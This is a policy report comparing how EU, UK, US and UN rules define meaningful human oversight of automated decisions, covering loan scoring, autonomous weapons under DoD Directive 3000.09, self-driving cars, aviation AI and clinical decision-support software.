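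For the plumber's bank, how far the result depended on the score therefore matters more than whether an officer signed. If an officer signs every refusal below a certain score, the signature does not take the decision out of Article 22. But the judgment sets no percentage for how often decisions must follow the score, and a high percentage would be as ambiguous as the low rejection rates in IMDA's audits of approvers.

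The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined a company's review process in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The company maintained that employees in a specialised team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found the human part little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers had done or that they had the knowledge and influence to make the review meaningful.

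Uber's problems with Article 22 have since become much more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on the company to automated decisions under the article. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, takes from this that Article 22 does not divide companies into developers and deployers as the AI Act does. A company that makes decisions about people owes them meaningful human involvement whether it bought or built its system.

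The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. If adopted, the change would give lenders less reason to keep a loan officer in the process just to avoid Article 22, though applicants could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

### The UK's rewritten test

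The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. Hogan Lovells dates the change to 5 February 2026. The new text, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling.

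The consequences of failing the test are milder than before. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO, the UK regulator, described the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A UK bank can now refuse the plumber automatically if it tells him about the decision and lets him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The bank therefore has less to gain from a sham human review, and the law guarantees the plumber human involvement only after the refusal and only if he asks for it. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

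Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Under a parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a legal effect counts only if it is adverse.

The most detailed account of what the human must do is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026. Involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should:

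- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and designing the system or entering the data does not count as review.

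The guidance separates the three versions of the loan system more sharply than Article 14 does. The officer at the approval gate can provide meaningful involvement if she really examines the file. With the one-hour veto window, only the refusals that the supervisor opens and considers would qualify, and the rest would be solely automated. The lending committee provides no meaningful involvement, however carefully it sets the risk limit. Under Article 14, however, the supervisor could still be an adequate overseer if she has the five abilities and the measures are proportionate to the risk.

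In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It does not say whether the manager asked the employee for a reason, or has ever decided against a warning. Much depends on these facts, which are hard to see. If she issues a warning whenever the system flags somebody, her review looks much like the lender's use of the SCHUFA score.

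The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO reviewed 30 employers' use of automated hiring tools and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The final guidance was due in the summer of 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming on 13 November.

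### California's three conditions

California's regulation itself defines the human's part in automated decisions. The state's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

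Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions. She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An officer who understands the score but never opens the plumber's file would fail the second condition, as would one who sees only the score when the plumber's earnings are relevant and available elsewhere. A business that fails the test has to give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. It can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the result. These rules would not cover much of a bank's loan data, because California's privacy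 law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, but a landlord or an employer would have no such exemption.

An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitates* a human decision, for example by producing a score used as a key factor. The agency dropped this in 2025. The result is narrower than SCHUFA, under which a score can itself be the decision even though a person at the lender makes the final choice.

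### What would prove that the human's part was real?

None of these regimes lists acceptable evidence. The table's entries on what would or would not help a business are inferences from the duties, guidance and rulings.

| Rule | What the business has to show | Evidence that would help | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Tests of the interface, override and stop functions; instructions for use | A stop button that no overseer can reach in time |
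| AI Act, two-person check | Two people separately confirmed the match | Log entries for both verifications | One person confirming twice |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseers are competent, trained, authorised and supported | Training records, written powers, staffing, system logs | An organisation chart |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence really influenced the decision | Case notes, reviewers' qualifications, decisions that departed from the output | A review team whose influence nobody can demonstrate |
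| UK GDPR | Meaningful involvement in each decision before it took effect | A record of how the person was involved in each case | Spot checks, or review only after a complaint |
| California | Knowledge, analysis and authority | Training records, the information consulted, power to change the result | Confirming a score without looking at anything else |

The evidence of compliance with Article 26 is mostly about the overseer, and a business can assemble it before the system makes any decisions. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to assume an organisation chart is enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not that she has been trained or what happens when she disagrees with the system.

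Under the GDPR, the UK rules and California's, the evidence has to concern the particular decision. If the plumber challenges his refusal, the bank needs to show what the officer did with his file, so a certificate from her training course is not enough. The UK draft guidance comes closest to a workable rule, since it tells organisations to record how the human was involved. But such a record may not show whether the human properly reviewed the case. If the screen requires the officer to tick "I have considered all relevant information" before she can continue, every file will contain the tick, whether or not she considered the information.

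Logs are harder to fake. They can show that an officer confirmed a refusal four seconds after it appeared, without opening the three years of earnings, which would be strong evidence against the bank under any of the decision-by-decision tests. A log showing that she had the file open for ten minutes would be much weaker evidence in the bank's favour, because she might not have been reading it.

Rates of disagreement are also limited evidence. Some overrides show that officers have the power to depart from the system and use it, and a court would have reason to be suspicious if there were none in 10,000 cases. But neither figure shows whether the officers overrode the system in the right cases. An officer who overrode one refusal in ten at random would look independent but would make the bank's decisions worse. To distinguish her from a good reviewer, the bank would have to know which refusals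 were wrong and how many of those she overturned, and no law in this group expressly requires it to find out. The draft European standard may come closest, through its clause on testing for automation bias.

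## What do military rules require before a weapon uses force?

US military policy does not require a person to approve each use of force by an autonomous weapon. The main rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not use the phrase "in the loop". It requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves the department to decide what is appropriate for each weapon. The directive is internal policy rather than legislation, so the department can rewrite it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

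### Who selects the target?

The directive sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, but the weapon may search for possible targets, identify and track them, time the shot and home in on what the operator chose. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack.

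| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's power after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | May be none | Not needed if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon | Can end the attack | Needed, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | May be none | Needed, except for some non-lethal uses |

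Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. An operator who is nominally in the loop could still have less power over an attack, once it has begun, than one who is on the loop. An operator using a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of twenty vehicles in one decision and fire missiles that nobody can recall. A person supervising an autonomous gun doesn't select the targets but may be able to stop the gun after the first shot.

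To count as supervised under the directive, a weapon must let its operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice and correct a fault, and the weapon can do unacceptable damage in three, the weapon does not meet this definition even if it has a working stop button. The directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable.

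### What does "appropriate" judgment require?

The standard covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come before launch. A commander might send a drone to attack any enemy radar that transmits in a certain valley over the next two hours. Nobody would check each radar before the drone attacked it. The commander would exercise her judgment when she chose the weapon, place and period, using what she knew about who else was in the valley. The directive neither accepts nor rules out this arrangement in general.

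Its other duties are more specific. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. None of these duties sets a minimum time for examining a target.

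The military rules require much more testing than the plumber's bank has to do. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. The tests must provide enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the commander's intended limits, including those on time and area. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. After the weapon enters service, the department has to monitor it, and changes to the system require further testing.

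The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. So if operators keep misreading a screen and attacking the wrong vehicles, the department cannot treat this as purely the operators' problem. But the department only has to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and sets none itself.

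### Which weapons need senior approval?

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

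At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they need evidence from the finished weapon, its interface and its training, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require both reviews again.

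The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their designers intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against very fast or very numerous attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment; and
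- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons must still allow for appropriate human judgment and pass testing and legal review. The exemptions for defence cover a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, because a rocket is equipment and there may be no time to ask for approval, but they would not cover a gun that targets people approaching a fence.

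The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA. The public has little way of checking how often the department reviews weapons or waives those reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon.

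Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though he notes that the department has never said so directly. The directive sets out how such weapons could get approval and does not ban them. Outsiders cannot tell whether any have been approved.

### The tanks that scatter

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes general classes of target, even one as narrow as all tanks of a single model.

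Just Security tests this definition with a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation appears to be a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan asks whether the drones may search their assigned area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

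The answer should depend on how the drones identify the tanks. Suppose an operator selects ten tanks and a surveillance aircraft tracks all of them from then on. Even after the tanks move, the operator's choice still identifies them, and the drones do not have to choose anything. If nobody tracks the tanks, the drones may have only a description, such as a certain model of tank within five kilometres of the last sighting. They would also attack an eleventh tank from another unit if it matched. Such a description defines a class of targets, and limiting it to an area doesn't make it a group that a person selected.

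In a harder case, software compares each tank it finds with the reconnaissance images and estimates a 90% chance that the tank belonged to the formation. The operator chose the formation, but the software determines which tanks were in it. Tan says that searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the drones then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

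The directive allows some uncertainty of this kind. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the procedures for using it "maximize the probability" that its sensor will see only what the operator selected. The directive sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether 90% is enough. Without any tracking, a 20-minute-old sighting of moving vehicles would be weak support for expecting the sensor to see only those vehicles.

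Two other provisions narrow the problem. Under the first, the drones should break off or ask for instructions if the attack no longer fits the commander's intentions. That may happen if she meant to hit a column on an open road and the tanks are now in a village. With their radio link jammed, the drones could only break off. Under the second, the department has to classify the swarm long before the battle. If engineers gave it a mode for hunting tanks by description, it needed senior approval before development, however the brigade intended to use it that morning.

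### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

Some weapons can do much more by themselves than their users permit. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", because a drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview cited by Tan, the company's chief executive said that an operator still has to make the final decision to attack.

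What happens in combat is harder to establish. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that flies into its target. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts off radio contact. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded full autonomy. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

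These accounts are good evidence that Russia has sent a drone with advanced autonomous functions into combat. They are much weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target in any particular strike, because a drone that can select targets may still have attacked one that a person chose. In a similar dispute after a 2021 UN report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked retreating forces autonomously, and the manufacturer disagreed.

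Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, is easier to classify from the published account. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course after losing the radio link, rank targets with onboard vision and detonate on impact. Under the US definitions, the drones seem semi-autonomous, even though no person controlled the last part of the flight.

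Both armies have a strong reason to use fewer people. CSIS estimates that one strike with a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

### Does the definition cover targeting software?

CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the department still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the important decisions are moving into software. A program might combine the feeds from 200 drones, pick out a convoy, and order the nearest armed drone to attack it. Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

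The directive's present wording already covers some of this. It defines an operator as a person, so an order from a program does not count as selection by an operator. If no person chose the convoy, the drone and the program together are an autonomous weapon. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so if the department buys targeting software separately, as an information system, it might never submit the software for review. The CSIS definition would make it much harder to skip that review.

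Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is broader than their own definition, which covers software that can select and engage targets, and it could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Reviewing so many programs would probably mean examining the targeting programs less carefully, so the narrower definition is better.

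Neither version would cover a program that only recommends targets for an officer to approve, because the officer still selects each target, at least formally, even if he spends only seconds on it.

### The update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This resembles on-the-loop oversight, except that monitoring outcomes and correcting the system afterwards might be enough. The memorandum does not direct the department to add or remove any requirement for human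 approval.

The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, and a search in early December found no published update. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it, so any changes are unknown. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to start work by October 2027 but does not mention a revised directive.

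Before the deadline passed, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the department how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from attacking US troops. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems the military had adopted hastily.

Companies that supply the military have tried to set stricter limits than the directive does. In early 2026, the department adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by designating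 the company a "supply chain risk".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The testing required by the directive should show whether he is right about a given weapon, but the department does not discuss individual reviews.

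Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. WILPF quotes what it calls the agreement's alleged wording, which says the department will not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, this clause may rule out very little. The department can also change the clause's effect by changing its own policy.

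NSPM-11 then required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. There is a reasonable case for these restrictions, since a commander should not lose a system in battle because its manufacturer objects. But they mean that limits on autonomous weapons have to come from the department, Congress or international law.

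### What the United Nations text covers

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible future instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed it.

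Aurel Sari sets out the report's central definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, unless an operator intervenes. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components. The group's chair considered the new phrase equivalent, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a program might confirm it, and any of several weapons might attack it, so the components of the "weapon" could change from one attack to the next. Some components might need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, even though they aren't weapons themselves. The UN text could therefore already cover much of the software that CSIS wants the US to include.

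Before the report's adoption, the chair stated for the record that the group's definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function, according to an automatic and unofficial UN transcript. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intention. A drone that could select its own targets, but whose designers intend it to attack only what an operator chooses, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the US definition and a lethal autonomous weapon under the group's.

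The chair's second point applies to the scattered tanks. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they identified. A category within which the system decides what to attack does not qualify. On this reading, ten tanks under continuous observation are still a specific group, but tanks that only match a description are not. The software with its 90% estimate would probably count as autonomous, because people would no longer determine which tanks belonged to the group.

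### How much control does it ask for?

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a condition for using these weapons in line with international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war. "Judgement" suggests that someone must be able to assess whether an attack would be lawful, and "control" suggests that this person must be able to limit what the weapon does. The commander with the radar-hunting drone might satisfy both by restricting its area and flight time, if she knows enough about the civilians there. The phrase does not imply that a person must approve each target.

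The same draft would have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, though they could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. It also restates existing law for all weapons: attacks must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm.

Türkiye read the final text narrowly. In the same United Nations transcript, its delegate stated that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as demanding constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, the text would still allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised. Türkiye also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. It was willing to join the consensus on that understanding, so the agreement is less substantial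 than it appears from the number of countries.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted firmer limits. ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the full scope of the July draft's definition and the draft's prohibitions on certain weapons and uses. The committee's own 2021 recommendations would add much more specific rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and require a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. An inspector could check most of these limits, but not the standard "context-appropriate".

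By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. Before that, Türkiye, Russia and the United States were among those opposed to making new rules binding, while others argued that existing law leaves gaps in accountability.

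### Britain, NATO and nuclear weapons

British policy also has no general requirement for human approval. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the phrase "appropriate human oversight" comes from the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the UK defence ministry's rules on AI. A wider policy document sets a goal of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

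These phrases differ in meaning. Oversight could mean watching a weapon that selects its own targets, while involvement could mean setting its limits weeks earlier. Judgment, the American term, does not necessarily include the power to stop an attack. But how much of each is required is decided case by case, so a British and an American officer could approve the same weapon under different wording.

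The US used the stricter label for nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end their use. This covers the advice that comes before a launch as well as the launch itself. If a program reports an incoming attack, for instance, a person has to help turn that report into advice for the president. Waiting for human approval can cause a delay, but that is usually a smaller risk than making an irreversible mistake that could kill millions.

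A 2024 framework for US security agencies turned the 2022 commitment into a ban on using AI to remove that person. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind the framework and its "associated guidance", which probably ended the ban. The commitment did not depend on the ban. Congress may pass a firmer rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and put some of the directive's testing requirements into law.

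### Should the wording stay flexible?

The US defended its flexible standard in a 2016 statement to the UN, which Just Security summarises. It argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's environment, what the weapon does, how much time there is and how it might fail. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles can't approve each interception, but a crew that has watched a parked vehicle for an hour has time to decide whether to attack it. A single fixed rule would either leave the ship undefended or permit careless attacks on vehicles.

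This is a good argument against a universal approval gate, but a weaker one for leaving the level of human judgment unspecified once the department knows which weapon it is buying and what it is for. The department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate, and it does not discuss individual reviews in public. An outsider who thinks the level was too low has no figure to compare it with. Flexible wording also makes international agreement easier, partly because governments can mean different things by it, as Türkiye's statement showed.

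The department could keep the general standard and still commit to a specific level of judgment for each weapon before using it. Senior reviewers already have to verify that the design allows for appropriate judgment, so they must have some idea of what that means for the weapon under review. They could record it as limits on targets, area and duration, and specify who can stop the weapon and how quickly. If the details have to stay secret, members of Congress with the right clearance could still check them. For the drone swarm, the record might specify how old a sighting can be before the drones need a new decision from the operator, so the brigade would know whether 20 minutes was too long.

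## What do regulators of vehicles, aircraft, medical software and trading require?

Some sector regulators define the human's role much more precisely than the AI Act or the Pentagon's directive does. A UN regulation on self-driving cars specifies what the car must do if the driver ignores a request to take over. EU trading rules require alerts to reach staff within five seconds. A California law allows only licensed clinicians to refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. An inspector can check much of this by timing alerts, placing test orders or looking up licences.

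### A car that asks its driver to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods without further commands. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these systems as driving in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021.

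The first version applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises an amendment adopted in June 2022, which raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, emergency manoeuvres that minimise risk, and data collection. The amended text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has been in force since 4 January 2023. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules.

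When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand. UNECE requires the car to switch off any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving as soon as it makes this request, but this doesn't affect the driver's phone. If the driver doesn't respond properly, the system must be able to stop the car, according to the regulation's introduction, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, because someone who is asleep or has left the driver's seat can't respond to the request.

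The interval between the takeover request and the automatic stop determines how much a driver can contribute. A driver who had ten seconds to respond would cover about 360 metres at 130 km/h and less than 170 metres at 60 km/h. The system has to handle that stretch of road safely by itself, whatever the driver is doing. Engineers can easily time the interval, but it is harder to establish whether the driver understands the traffic around him when he takes the wheel, which is why researchers run takeover experiments.

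None of the three labels fits this driver well. He approves nothing, so he is not in the loop. He may use the car's screens for other things, so he isn't monitoring the system as someone on the loop would. He is a fallback, and the regulation doesn't rely on him completely. The car stops if he does nothing, whereas the bank's refusal goes out if the supervisor doesn't veto it within an hour.

### Who is the "user-in-charge"?

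The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives this fallback a legal status. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence arising from how the car drives. For example, if the car breaks the speed limit by itself, the user-in-charge isn't guilty of speeding.

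The company behind the self-driving feature is responsible for the driving. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by a UK transport safety council, explains that the user-in-charge still has to keep the car roadworthy and resume control when notified. Some vehicles will be able to drive the whole journey without a user-in-charge, with a separate operator overseeing everything other than the driving.

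The Act also sets conditions for when a car counts as driving itself. One, quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, is that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that needs an attentive driver to correct it therefore isn't self-driving in UK law. This makes it harder for a company to sell a car as self-driving and then blame the occupant for not watching it. The distinction matters in cases like the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a safety driver was supposed to be supervising a test car.

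Responsibility can return to the occupant after a transition demand. The UK Parliament defined this as a demand to assume control by the end of a "transition period", which begins when the car communicates the demand. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* lists the time after such a demand as an example of when the protection from liability no longer applies. A court could use the car's records to establish when the demand came and when the period ended, which is far easier than establishing how attentive the occupant was. However, the definition does not specify the period's length in seconds, and the user-in-charge provision was not yet in force when the Act became law in 2024.

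### Aviation's three levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much of people's work it takes over. Level 1 systems assist a person, perhaps by highlighting an obstacle on a pilot's display. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", in which systems can make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which EASA expects the human user to be remote or absent during the operation, as might be the case with an uncrewed cargo aircraft.

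A Level 1 system usually leaves a person in the loop, and Level 2 mostly resembles on-the-loop oversight. At Level 3, a remote user might still be able to intervene, but if there is no user, people can only be in command. The level therefore does not determine who can stop the aircraft or how quickly they must be able to do it.

The levels come from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance. The second issue covers Levels 1 and 2, and the proposed third extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning. EASA already applies the papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. Much of the detail that a pilot or manufacturer needs could appear in those conditions.

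EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, which went out for three months of consultation, covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, describes the work as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14. Requirements similar to that article's could therefore apply to aircraft indirectly.

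In a 2026 paper, EASA warns that human operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. A good test would have to cover both, because if an inspector counted only the bad outputs that pilots caught, a pilot who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

### When can a clinician check the software?

In the United States, a health professional's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether medical software is regulated as a device. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must also work with medical information, support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

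The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January, replacing a version only three weeks old. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the medical information it needs, with data quality requirements;
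- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies; and
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure, based on the diagnosis, laboratory results and practice guidelines. A doctor with enough time and training can compare the recommendation with the guidelines and notice, for instance, that the software had no recent blood test. She needs enough information to disagree with good reason, but she doesn't have to understand every calculation.

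Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Its paired examples differ mainly in urgency. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can avoid device regulation, but not if the pathway is for acute pain after an injury. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of a cardiovascular event can also avoid it, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

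The 2026 revision moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) considers the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and says the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical. The 24-hour example helps only a little, because the period a prediction covers is a poor measure of the time available to review it. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours could have an hour to check the software's reasons, or two minutes.

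The guidance is also less strict about software that makes only one recommendation. The FDA generally wants clinicians to see options, because a single specific output may direct their judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, provided the software meets the other criteria. This is reasonable, since adding bad options wouldn't make anyone's review more careful, but the clinician must then think of the alternatives herself.

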